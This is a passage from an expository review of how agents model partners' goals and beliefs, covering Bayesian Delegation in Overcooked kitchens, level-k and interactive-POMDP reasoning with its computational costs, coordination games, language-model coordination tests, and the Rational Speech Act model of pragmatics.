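The people in these experiments only watched, whereas a partner has to make the same inference and then act on it, often within a few seconds. *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces an algorithm for this called Bayesian Delegation and tests it in kitchens modelled on Overcooked. The cooks, who cannot communicate, chop tomatoes and lettuce, put them on plates and deliver them.

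The designers break each recipe into sub-tasks, such as "chop the tomato" or "put the tomato on a plate". A hypothesis is an allocation, which assigns every cook to a sub-task. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four allocations. In two of them the cooks split the work, and in the other two they do the same sub-task together. Each cook repeats the following steps.

1. List the allocations whose sub-tasks the cooks can start now. Give a higher prior to those with sub-tasks that take less time.
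2. After every move, update the probability of each allocation by inverse planning, using the actions of all the cooks.
3. Choose the most probable allocation and take on the sub-task it assigns to oneself.
4. If the partner has a different sub-task, predict its route and plan around it. If both have the same one, plan as though a single controller were moving both cooks, and carry out one's own part.

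The priors start afresh whenever the cooks finish a sub-task or a new one becomes available.

In the second step, a cook ignores what it privately intends and judges its own role as an outside observer would. This helps the cooks agree, because they all reason from the same public history. For example, two cooks may each be holding something the other needs, one a plate and the other lettuce. Cooks that don't update their beliefs often get stuck, while a cook using Bayesian Delegation can infer what its partner is trying to do and put its own item down.

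The third step is simpler than the corresponding step in HBA, which weighs every type by its probability. A cook that acts only on the most probable allocation behaves the same way whether that allocation has probability 0.4 or 0.99. It has no way to choose an action that would be safe under several allocations, or one that would reveal what its partner is doing.

### Scores with identical and unfamiliar partners

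Wu and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler cooks:

- Uniform Priors updates its beliefs but starts with every allocation equally likely.
- Fixed Beliefs starts with the same priors as Bayesian Delegation but never updates them.
- Divide and Conquer updates its beliefs but never considers sharing a sub-task.
- Greedy does whichever sub-task it can finish soonest and ignores its partner.

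They used three recipes in three kitchens. One kitchen was open, one had a narrow gap between its halves, and in the third a counter separated the cooks completely, so they had to pass things over it. The table shows the average number of time steps a team took, with a limit of 100. The last column averages each cook's results across pairings with the four other types, and comes from a preprint of the same work, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), *Too many cooks*.

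| Cook | Two identical cooks | Three identical cooks | Paired with the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.29 | 34.52 | 48.25 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.58 | 41.34 | 50.00 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.42 | 56.84 | 48.84 |
| Divide and Conquer | 71.57 | 67.21 | 62.49 |
| Greedy | 71.11 | 75.87 | 63.40 |

Bayesian Delegation was fastest in every column, but much of its advantage when paired with one identical partner came from the prior. Fixed Beliefs, which learns nothing from its partner's actions, was only about two steps slower there. Updating beliefs helped more with three cooks, saving about seven steps. Divide and Conquer and Greedy did badly partly because they could not plan to pass food across the counter in the divided kitchen.

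With unfamiliar partners, the difference between Bayesian Delegation and Uniform Priors was smaller than the margin of error. The comparison is slightly unfair to Bayesian Delegation, since the other cooks' averages include games with it and its own average does not. When the partner was Greedy, Bayesian Delegation took 58.9 steps, compared with 60.7 for Uniform Priors and 63.3 for Fixed Beliefs. But even the unfamiliar partners used the same planner and list of sub-tasks. None followed a convention that the algorithm could not represent, so these results provide little evidence about partners who do.

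*Too many cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a conference paper on an earlier version of the algorithm, compared the algorithm's inferences with people's. Forty-five participants watched six scenes of two cooks at work and judged which sub-tasks each cook was doing. Bayesian Delegation's inferences had a correlation of 0.73 with their answers. The correlation was 0.64 for a version that kept its initial beliefs, which favoured sub-tasks whose objects were close together, and 0.29 for a version that gave every allocation the same probability throughout. Here too, a sensible prior accounted for most of the fit, and updating improved it further.

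### How the planning work adds up

For each hypothesis about a partner, a planner must work out what the partner would do if the hypothesis were true. In Wang and colleagues' pseudocode, each cook runs its planner for every allocation on the list whenever the list changes. Each simulation of a recipe, lasting at most 100 time steps, used one processor core for roughly three hours and up to 15 gigabytes of memory.

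There are kⁿ ways to assign one of k sub-tasks to each of n cooks, so the number of allocations grows exponentially with the size of the team. Four sub-tasks give 16 allocations for two cooks, 64 for three and 4,096 for six. With a single partner there are only k², which is polynomial in the number of sub-tasks, so the number of allocations alone doesn't make modelling one partner intractable.

A program could also reuse some of the planning. If two cooks are working separately, one cook's best route to the tomato is much the same whether the other is fetching lettuce or a plate. Shared sub-tasks are harder to plan because the program has to consider combinations of moves. Each cook can step in four directions or stay still, so two cooks have 25 joint moves at each time step and three have 125.

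Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in a book chapter also called *Too Many Cooks*, acknowledge that their algorithms "scale poorly with the number of agents". They suggest that norms and conventions may be a less demanding but less flexible way for larger groups to coordinate. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, similarly note that cooperating people and animals can often manage with shallow models of each other because they share norms, and that modelling partners who are also reasoning about them takes more time and energy.

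Inferring beliefs as well as goals further increases the computation, because the observer has to consider each goal together with each belief. To infer where the carts were in Baker and colleagues' second experiment, the model needed a plan for each of 24 possible worlds and each belief the student might have started with. Baker and colleagues warn that considering every combination at once could become intractable in more complex settings. They suggest that people might instead alternate between estimating desires from their current guess about beliefs and revising that guess.

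A longer list can also make actions harder to interpret. In the conference paper, Bayesian Delegation did poorly in the open kitchen on the recipe with the most combinations of sub-tasks. A cook who moved down might have been fetching a plate, walking around its partner towards the food or getting out of the way. A shorter list avoids this difficulty but may leave out what a real partner wants. The collaborative agent in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy With Implicit Guidance Agent*, for example, chose among a few target objectives, and its designers say their results don't show whether the method would scale to the variety of people's priorities and preferences.

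### Partners who do not plan as expected

Inverse planning can fail even when the list contains the partner's true goal, because the partner may not pursue it as the planner predicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that two cooks who work together for a long time might agree to always walk clockwise to avoid colliding. Suppose the cook in the earlier example wants a dish but has a similar habit of keeping to the east side of the kitchen, and so begins with two steps east. With β = 1, the observer's probability that the cook wants an onion rises from 0.50 to 0.82 after the first step and 0.97 after the second.

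The formula allows for mistakes but treats them as independent. If a partner takes the same detour out of habit, the observer counts each step of it as new evidence for the wrong goal. Lowering β would make the observer less confident, but it would also slow learning about partners who do take the shortest route.

The same problem arises with partners who plan badly. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect too much rationality from each other, especially outside simple tasks such as walking to get food. A machine that reproduces human judgements could therefore make the same error. The observer can add habits and common mistakes to its hypotheses, but each addition multiplies the number of cases to plan for, and the hypotheses begin to resemble the list of policies that inverse planning was meant to replace.

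Inverse planning alone can't infer some conventions. In the signalling game, suppose Bob assumes that Alice plans rationally and wants him to guess the number, but he has no hypotheses about codes. If no signal has a meaning yet, A, B, C and D are equally good ways to communicate any number, so Bob expects Alice to choose each with probability 1/4. He learns nothing from her signal and does best to bail out in all 16 rounds, for a score of 0. With the list of 24 codes, he averaged about 13. To match that, his hypotheses about Alice's beliefs would have to include how she expects him to interpret each signal. This would reintroduce the 24 codes and require Bob to model Alice as reasoning about him.

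## Beliefs about beliefs

Inverse planning treats the partner as someone who plans in a world that the agent only observes. But the agent is part of that world, and the partner may be trying to predict the agent too. Suppose that in the signalling game Alice plays C for the number 2, and Bob guesses 3. Alice concludes that Bob takes C to mean 3. Bob then learns the true number and concludes that Alice uses C for 2. If the next number is 3, Alice plays C and Bob guesses 2. Both conclusions were reasonable, but the guess is wrong again because neither player allowed for the other's learning.

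People adapt to machines in the same way. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) describes a small study in which ten people played a version of Twenty Questions with a program that had to find a target word. The program asked whether other words were relevant to the target, and the player answered yes or no. One version of the program treated each answer as a plain report of relevance. The other assumed that players had a model of the program and chose their answers to steer its next question. Each person played with both versions on 20 target words, and they did better with the second. The difference was statistically significant after 12 questions.

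### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

Level-k reasoning is the simplest way to represent a partner who is modelling the agent. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about the partner. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player to a level-1 partner, and so on. The Rational Speech Act framework uses a similar ladder for speakers and listeners.

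The two diners missed each other on the first evening because A went to Luigi's and B went to Fabio's. Suppose a level-0 diner goes back to the same restaurant the next evening.

| Level | What the diner expects the partner to do | What the diner does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No expectation | Goes back to the same restaurant |
| 1 | Go back to the same restaurant | Switches |
| 2 | Switch | Goes back to the same restaurant |
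| 3 | Go back to the same restaurant | Switches |

A and B meet only if one has an even level and the other an odd one, so two diners at the same level miss each other, like the identical learners in the section on Bayesian inference. A level-k player models a partner correctly only if that partner is exactly one level below.

The cognitive hierarchy, which the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, relaxes this assumption. A player at level k thinks a partner could be at any lower level and gives each level a probability. If a level-2 diner thinks that 60% of partners are at level 1 and 40% at level 0, the diner expects going back to the same restaurant to work 60% of the time and switching to work 40% of the time, and so goes back. If the percentages were reversed, the diner would switch. The player therefore has to estimate how common each level is,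 which is the same problem as choosing a prior over types.

### The interactive POMDP

The diners saw everything that happened. To model partners who see different things, researchers start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of planning for one agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and uses them to plan. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) extended this model to several agents by making the partner's mind part of the state, and called the result an interactive POMDP.

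Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MuMA-ToM*, give a compact notation for it. Write s for the physical state, g for the partner's goal and b for the partner's belief, with a subscript for the level:

- Level 0: the state is s.
- Level 1: the state is (s, b₀, g).
- Level l: the state is (s, bₗ₋₁, g).

At level 0, the agent treats the partner's actions as noise in the environment. At level 1, it assigns a probability to each combination of physical state, partner's goal and partner's belief about the physical state. At level 2, the partner's belief includes the agent's own belief and goal. The original version also includes everything else that affects the partner's planning, such as its available actions and how well it can observe.

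Shi and colleagues use the model to interpret household scenes. In one, David puts a book on a desk and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. If Sarah is trying to help, she must believe that David wants the book on the coffee table. To reach this conclusion, an observer must represent Sarah's belief about David's goal, but doesn't need to know what David really wants.

### One update at level 1

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) works through a belief update in a game where two players, A and B, face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. A player receives 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which reveals the tiger's location with 85% accuracy. Each player gets their own reward, so this is not a common-payoff game. They still have to predict each other, because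 the tiger moves to a random door whenever either player opens one. A player who listens can also hear, with 90% accuracy, whether the other player's door creaks.

Suppose A has no idea where the tiger is and believes that B has no idea either. A listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. A then updates its belief as follows.

1. A solves B's planning problem to find out what B would have done. With a belief of 0.5, B's best action is to listen.
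2. A works out what the two actions did to the world. Nobody opened a door, so the tiger stayed where it was.
3. A works out what B may have heard, and what B would now believe. After a growl from the left B's probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and after a growl from the right it is 0.15.
4. A multiplies the probability of B's observation by the probability of its own, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

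If the tiger is on the left, the probability that A hears a growl from the left and no creak is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765. If it is on the right, the probability is 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135.

| Tiger | Growl B heard | B's belief that the tiger is on the left | Weight | A's probability for this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.765 = 0.650 | 0.72 |
| Left | Right | 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.765 = 0.115 | 0.13 |
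| Right | Left | 0.85 | 0.15 × 0.135 = 0.020 | 0.02 |
| Right | Right | 0.15 | 0.85 × 0.135 = 0.115 | 0.13 |

A now puts the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.85, as it would alone. It also puts the probability that B thinks so at about 0.75. A needs this second number to predict when B will open a door. If B looks only one step ahead, it will keep listening until it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, because opening a door then has a higher expected reward than listening.

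### The same update at level 2

At level 2, A considers that B may also be modelling A's beliefs. Each hypothesis about B's mind previously contained one number, B's probability that the tiger is on the left. It now contains a table like the one above, with B's probability for each combination of the tiger's position and A's belief.

The steps are the same, but two of them take far more work. In step 1, A must solve the planning problem of a partner who is predicting A, so A has to solve its own level-0 planning problem for each belief that B thinks A might have. In step 3, B may have made any of six possible observations: a growl from either side, together with a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence. For each one, A has to run the whole level-1 update from B's point of view. With two possible positions for the tiger, a program that follows the procedure literally runs 12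 level-1 updates to complete one level-2 update for a single starting hypothesis about what B believes.

Even writing down a level-2 belief is difficult. In general, A's level-1 belief is a curve over all the values between 0 and 1 that B's probability could take. A level-2 belief is a probability distribution over such curves, and describing one curve can take any number of parameters. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove that, without a limit on the curves' complexity, no computable level-2 belief can assign a probability to all of them. Programs therefore use a short list of candidate curves or a random sample of curves.

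### What each level costs

Suppose A considers M models of B, each model of B contains M models of A, and so on down to level 0. If a program solves every model afresh each time it occurs, it must solve Mˡ models in the bottom layer for an agent at level l. With M = 10, that is 10 models for level 1, 100 for level 2 and 10,000 for level 4. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* gives the same estimate, where each model requires solving an ordinary POMDP, which is already hard.

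Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz represent a belief by a set of randomly sampled states, each of which contains a sampled set for the partner's belief, and so on. The total number of samples still grows exponentially with the level of nesting. In their tests on the tiger game and a machine-maintenance problem, more samples brought the answer closer to the correct one at levels 1 and 2, but level 2 needed considerably more for similar accuracy.

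*Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) simulates a pursuit on a map of Bremen, where the same multiplication occurs. At each step, the program samples K routes for the chaser and, for each of these, L routes for a runner trying to avoid the chaser, which makes K × L imagined runner routes. Later work trains networks in advance to approximate such nested inferences.

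The count grows exponentially with the level but, for a fixed level, only polynomially with the number of models. At level 2 it is M², which is quadratic, like the k² allocations for two cooks in the previous section. Nesting alone makes belief modelling computationally intractable only if the level has to rise as the problem gets bigger.

### When the cost grows only in proportion to the level

Mˡ also counts the same work many times. Suppose Bob considers 24 codes for Alice, each imagined Alice considers 24 ways Bob might read her, and each imagined Bob considers 24 codes again. The bottom layer then has 13,824 entries. But if the same 24 candidates appear in every branch, a program can solve each one once per level and reuse the answer, so three levels require 72 solutions.

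*A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea in a model of a trust game. In each of 10 rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. Each player tries to infer how guilty the other would feel about ending up with more money. The program works upwards from the lowest level, storing what each kind of player would do after every possible history. To work out what a level-4 investor would do, it looks up the stored answers for the levels below. Its running time and memory use grow linearly with the level.

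This works because the rules leave only the partner's next move uncertain. Both players see every investment and repayment, so they have the same history. A player's belief about the other's guilt is hidden, but it follows from that history and from starting assumptions built into the model. The answer to what a level-2 investor would do now therefore depends only on the history and the kind of investor, so it is the same in every branch of the reasoning.

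In the tiger game, by contrast, B's belief depends on growls that A did not hear, so A has no single public history from which to look up what B would do. With six possible observations per round, B could have any of 7,776 private histories after five rounds of listening. A has to assign probabilities to these histories, and at level 2 it also has to consider the probabilities B assigns to what A heard. Some histories lead to the same belief, so A can share some of the computation between them. Hanabi and the kitchens with limited vision in *OvercookedV2* present the same difficulty. The original Overcooked, in which both cooks see everything, is closer to the trust game.

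Storing solutions does not reduce the computation needed to look further ahead. Hula and colleagues simplified the game to five possible investments and five possible repayments. An investor who sends nothing leaves the trustee no choice, so a round has 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 possible outcomes. Four rounds have about 194,000 possible sequences of outcomes, and seven rounds have 1.8 billion. They limited planning to four rounds, whereas an earlier version of the model had sampled up to seven. Simulating a full game between a level-4 investor and a level-3 trustee then took under two minutes and used 0.8 gigabytes of memory.

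They also found little use for higher levels, since simulated players above level 4 did nothing qualitatively new. Their levels start at −1, with a player who neither learns nor plans. A level-2 investor sees through a trustee who builds up trust to exploit it later, whereas a level-0 investor keeps paying almost to the end. Planning ahead could matter more than nesting. A level-1 trustee who looked four rounds ahead deceived a level-2 investor who looked only two ahead.

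### Depth in the Tacit Communication Game

The trust game rewards some deception, but in the Tacit Communication Game the players have exactly the same interests and need to invent a code. Each has a token in the centre of a 3 × 3 grid, and only the sender knows where both tokens should finish. The sender moves first, one square at a time, and has to finish on the right square while showing the receiver where to go. The receiver then chooses a square. Both learn whether they succeeded, but after a failure the receiver does not learn which square was right.

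De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, simulated pairs of players until they had succeeded with all 56 combinations of target squares. A zero-order sender learns which movements lead to which response, as someone might learn what the unlabelled buttons on a coffee machine do. A first-order player also imagines being a zero-order partner, and a second-order player imagines being a first-order one. Players can fall back on a lower order if their predictions fail. The table shows the average number of failed attempts, first for senders who prefer the shortest route and then for senders who, as people usually do, prefer a short route through the receiver's target.

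| Sender's order | Receiver's order | Failures, shortest route | Failures, route through the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 771 | 776 |
| 0 | 1 | 49 | 7 |
| 0 | 2 | 290 | 109 |
| 1 | 0 | 221 | 225 |
| 1 | 1 | 139 | 85 |
| 1 | 2 | 108 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 258 | 249 |
| 2 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 144 | 0 |

Two zero-order players fail nearly 14 times per combination, which is worse than guessing. They have the same problem as Alice and Bob at the start of this section. If the receiver wrongly goes to square 6, the sender concludes that the same movements will send the receiver to 6 again, while the receiver concludes that those movements mean any square except 6.

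A first-order receiver solves this by working out what the sender must now believe, and from then on treats the movements as a signal for square 6. But if the sender is also first-order, he expects the receiver to avoid square 6, so they misunderstand each other again and failures rise from 49 to 139. A second-order receiver paired with a zero-order sender does even worse, with 290 failures. As with the two diners, extra depth of reasoning can hurt when it doesn't match the partner's.

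Second-order reasoning eliminates failures only when senders prefer to pass through the receiver's target. Suppose the receiver should finish in the top right corner and the sender in the top left. If the sender goes right, up, left and left, a first-order receiver will hesitate between the top right corner and the square below it. A second-order sender foresees this and goes up, right, left and left, which leaves the corner as the only candidate. The receiver can infer this because, in the model, she has the same preferences about routes as the sender. Without the preference for passing through the target, no pair did better than a zero-order sender with a first-order receiver.

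The simulations measure failed attempts but not the computation each player needs. Nesting can reduce the number of observations needed: one extra level for one player cut failures from 771 to 49. The extra computation is worthwhile if failures are serious and the partner's level is easy to guess. People succeeded in over 95% of attempts at the ordinary version of the game, so they evidently don't start from zero-order learning.

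### Who knows what about whom

Language models allow a different test, in which the experimenter varies what the players know about each other. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, gave two copies of the same model different professions and asked them to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one scenario the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The word that they should choose depends on what they know:

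- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor can allow for that.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

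In all three conditions, both players know who knows what. Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on 10 scenarios with three prompts, for 90 games per model. Two players choosing at random would agree on some word in 25% of games, and on the expected word in about 6%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game of the first two conditions. The other models generally did so in 20% to 30% of games in the second condition, and they failed most often because the player who knew more didn't allow for what the other didn't know. In the third condition, most models scored between 10% and 30% when the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Without that instruction, almost all failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only frontier model tested, so the low scores are mainly those of smaller models.

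In these failures, many models lost track of who knew what, for example by assuming that the partner knew something only the model had been told. Others tracked this correctly and still chose the wrong word. The failures have little to do with the number of levels. If a level-0 player picks the word for its own profession, the surgeon gets the second condition right without any theory of mind, and the tailor needs only level 1.

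The expected answer in the third condition is also debatable. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the partner is a surgeon, and a surgeon who sees "fabric" might guess that the partner is a tailor. "Stitches" would then be a sensible choice for both. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people on the task, so nobody knows how often two people would choose "bicycle".

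## Pragmatic reasoning with the Rational Speech Act model

Nested reasoning needs a starting point, and the one in the dinner game was arbitrary. A level-0 diner goes back to the same restaurant, but could just as well switch. Language provides a less arbitrary starting point because its speakers already roughly agree on what words mean. For example, they agree that "blue" describes blue things. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model starts from these literal meanings and describes how a listener works out what a speaker means in a particular situation. Linguists call the study of this step pragmatics.

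Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the model in 2012. It puts into equations the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that listeners can infer what a speaker has left unsaid by assuming that the speaker is trying to be truthful, informative and brief.

### From literal meaning to intended meaning

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out the basic version of the model in three equations. A speaker wants a listener to pick out one object from several. Here o is an object, u is an utterance, and P(o) is the probability the listener gives o before hearing the utterance. T(u, o) is 1 if u is true of o and 0 if it is false.

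The literal listener, L₀, rules out every object of which the utterance is false:

L₀(o | u) ∝ P(o) × T(u, o)

The pragmatic speaker, S₁, favours utterances that would lead a literal listener to the right object:

S₁(u | o) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(o | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as the effort of producing a long one. α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance, like β in inverse planning.

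The pragmatic listener, L₁, applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

L₁(o | u) ∝ P(o) × S₁(u | o)

The last equation is a case of inverse planning, with the object as the speaker's goal and the utterance as the action. The recursion can continue with a speaker S₂ who reasons about L₁, and so on.

Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, all equally likely, and the speaker must choose one word from "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". No word carries a penalty, and α is 1. The exponential and the logarithm then cancel, so the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would pick the right object. For the blue circle, that chance is 1 with "circle" and 1/2 with "blue", so the speaker is twice as likely to say "circle" as "blue".

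| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A literal listener who hears "blue" considers the two blue objects equally likely. The pragmatic listener rescales the numbers in the "blue" column, 1/2 and 1/3, so that they sum to 1, which gives 0.6 for the square and 0.4 for the circle. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

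With α = 4, the probability of the square rises to 0.89, because a more careful speaker would hardly ever call the circle "blue". The listener's prior can reverse the conclusion. If α is 1 and the listener initially thinks the speaker is three times as likely to mean the blue circle as the blue square, it assigns the circle a probability of 2/3 after hearing "blue".

### How well the model fits people

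Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, compared the model's predictions with the choices people made between three figures in an earlier online experiment. One figure had a moustache, one had glasses and a moustache, and one had a hat and glasses. A listener who hears "glasses" should lean towards the figure with glasses and a moustache, because a speaker who meant the figure with the hat could have said "hat". The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with people's choices when the modelled listener reasoned about a speaker who reasons about a literal listener. Many further rounds of reasoning made the fit worse.

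A high correlation is easy to get in such a small game. In four of the nine combinations of word and figure, the word is false of the figure. At α = 1, the literal listener's predictions have a correlation of 0.96 with the pragmatic listener's. Stronger support for the model comes from the range of language that researchers have explained with extended versions of it, including hyperbole, metaphor and politeness.

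Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that an extra round of reasoning need not improve communication. Each round never lowers the sum of a measure of how randomly the speaker chooses words and α times the average usefulness of those words, but the average usefulness itself can fall. In a simulation where words applied to objects to varying degrees, it rose with further reasoning at α = 1.2 and fell at α = 0.9.

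### Learning what a partner's words mean

In the basic model, both partners have the same lexicon, the table of which words are true of which objects, but real partners may not. A doctor who says "sclerotic aorta" to a new patient can't be sure the patient knows the phrase. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke et al., 2021) therefore treats the partner's lexicon as something to infer, which lets the model describe how conventions form.

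Write ℓ for a partner's lexicon and G for what the agent believes about the wider community's usage. D is the record of play with this partner, including the object the speaker meant, the words used and the object the listener chose. The agent updates both beliefs together:

P(ℓ, G | D) ∝ P(D | ℓ) × P(ℓ | G) × P(G)

The first factor on the right comes from the RSA equations, which predict how someone with lexicon ℓ would speak or respond. The second encodes the assumption that a partner's lexicon resembles the community's but can differ from it. When choosing words, a speaker averages their usefulness over all the lexicons the listener might have, weighting each lexicon by its probability.

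The smallest case has two objects, a circle and a square, and two invented words, "niwa" and "mawa". If each word means one object, there are four possible lexicons. In this example, a speaker who has no true word for an object picks a word at random. Suppose the speaker says "niwa" and the listener learns that the target was the circle.

| "niwa" means | "mawa" means | Chance of saying "niwa" for the circle | Listener's probability afterwards |
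|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Circle | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Circle | Square | 1 | 1/2 |
| Square | Circle | 0 | 0 |
| Square | Square | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The listener is now 75% sure that "niwa" means the circle, and also 75% sure that "mawa" means the square, although nobody has used that word. If "mawa" meant the circle, the speaker might have said "mawa" instead. In the signalling game, Bob could rule out meanings in this way because his list of 24 codes included only those in which each action stood for a different number. Here the listener infers the likely meaning of "mawa" from the speaker's choice of "niwa".

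After a misunderstanding, the partners can draw conflicting conclusions about a word, as Alice and Bob did in the section on beliefs about beliefs. Hawkins and colleagues reduce the problem by giving older evidence less weight. In most of their simulations, each round counts 0.8 times as much as the next. In 1,000 simulated pairs with two words and no initial preferences, communication became more accurate over 30 rounds, and which word ended up meaning which object depended on chance choices in the early rounds.

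The model also explains why partners' descriptions get shorter. In a common experiment, people repeatedly describe abstract shapes to each other. Someone who begins with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" may say just "martini" a few rounds later. Suppose a speaker has two words for an object and is only 55% sure of each. Using one word gives the listener the wrong idea with probability 0.45. Using both does so only if both are wrong, which has probability of about 0.20. In about half of cases the words contradict each other, and the model assumes the listener then ignores them. As the listener keeps choosing correctly, the speaker becomes surer of each word, and the second is no longer worth the effort.

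### Conventions that spread from one partner to the next

If two people have settled on the word "martini", either of them might expect a stranger to understand it too. Hawkins and colleagues compared their hierarchical model with two simpler ones, one in which an agent keeps a single lexicon for everybody and one in which it starts a new lexicon with each partner.

| Model | Descriptions get longer again with a new partner | Opening descriptions get shorter from one partner to the next |
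|---|---|---|
| One lexicon for everybody | No | Yes |
| A separate lexicon for each partner | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical | Yes | Yes |

In the main experiment, 92 people in 23 groups of four described shapes made from tangram pieces. In each round, a speaker typed a description of one of four shapes in a chat box, and a listener picked a shape. Both then learned the answer and earned a bonus if the listener was right. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three members of the group, taking turns as speaker and listener.

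People behaved as the hierarchical model predicted. Their descriptions got shorter as they kept playing with the same partner and longer when the partner changed, but their first descriptions for each new partner were shorter than their first descriptions for the previous one. People who were not currently playing together also came to use more of the same words.

Practice could account for part of this. People might get better at describing shapes to anyone, while still learning each partner's usage separately. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that their data on description length can't exclude this explanation. Their best evidence against it is that members of each group converged on the same short descriptions, which differed between groups. Practice alone would not produce this pattern.

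A further experiment showed that the task affects which conventions form. Pairs of people used 16 invented words to refer to eight objects, such as light and dark blue squares. When the speaker never had to distinguish between such similar objects, pairs used an average of 5.5 different words per block of 16 rounds and gave some words general meanings, such as "blue square". When the speaker always had to distinguish between them, pairs used an average of 8.3 words. The simulations produced the same pattern, although people took longer than simulated agents to learn the finer distinctions.

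### Too many utterances and too many lexicons

Reasoning about reasoning takes little computation in the basic model. With four words and three objects, each layer is a table of 12 numbers that a program can calculate from the layer below. The computation grows only linearly with the number of layers, as in the trust game, because both partners see the same objects and hear the same words.

The first large computation is in the speaker's equation. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program has to divide each one by the total score of every utterance the speaker could have produced, a step that the sign ∝ leaves out. This is easy with four words, but in a widely used collection of games in which people describe colour patches, the vocabulary has about 1,400 words, which make 2.7 billion strings of three words and 5 × 10¹⁵ strings of five. Most are gibberish, but the number of sensible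 ones also grows quickly with length.

The second computational problem arises when the agent doesn't know its partner's lexicon. If every word can be true or false of every object, there are 2^(words × objects) possible lexicons.

| Words | Objects | Possible true-or-false tables | Possible lexicons if each word means exactly one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4,096 | 81 |
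| 10 | 10 | about 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

An exact program runs the speaker's calculation once for each lexicon, partly because pragmatic reasoning links the listener's beliefs about different words. A listener who ignored the other words the speaker could have used would need only a separate belief about each word. With ten words that each mean one of ten objects, this would take only 100 numbers. But a pragmatic listener draws conclusions about one word from the speaker's use of another, so separate beliefs lose information. In the example above, the listener gave a probability of 3/4 to "niwa" meaning the circle and 3/4 to "mawa" meaning the square. Multiplying these gives 9/16, but the probability that both are true is 1/2.

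Hawkins and colleagues call the full Bayesian update "clearly intractable", agreeing with Shih and colleagues about this version of the method. The computation required limited their own simulations. In the last experiment, their simulated agents had eight words and four objects, while people had 16 words and eight objects.

### Considering only a sample of utterances

The most direct way to avoid summing over every sentence is to consider only a few plausible ones. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, trained one neural network to write captions for cartoon scenes and another to guess which of two scenes a caption described. Neither network learned from examples of people trying to tell two scenes apart. The program described a scene in three steps.

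1. The captioning network wrote a number of candidate captions, ignoring the other scene.
2. The listening network estimated how likely each one was to lead a listener to the right scene.
3. The program chose the caption with the best score, with a small weight on how natural the captioning network found it.

Suppose both scenes contain an owl but only the target contains a tree. "The owl is wearing a hat" may be true of the target, but "the owl is sitting in the tree" identifies it. The weight on naturalness stopped the program from choosing odd sentences that happened to get the right response from the listening network.

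With human listeners, accuracy on development scenes depended on the number of candidates:

| Candidate captions | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners who chose the right scene | 66% | 75% | 83% | 85% |

The program got most of the benefit from considering just 100 candidate sentences, a tiny fraction of all possible sentences. On new scenes, it reached 81% with 100 candidates, compared with 69% for an earlier method that trained a captioning network to favour distinctive descriptions. When the scenes differed by only one object, the figures were 68% and 58%. The networks are long out of date, but later programs still divide the work between proposing candidates and judging them.

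### Choosing one word at a time

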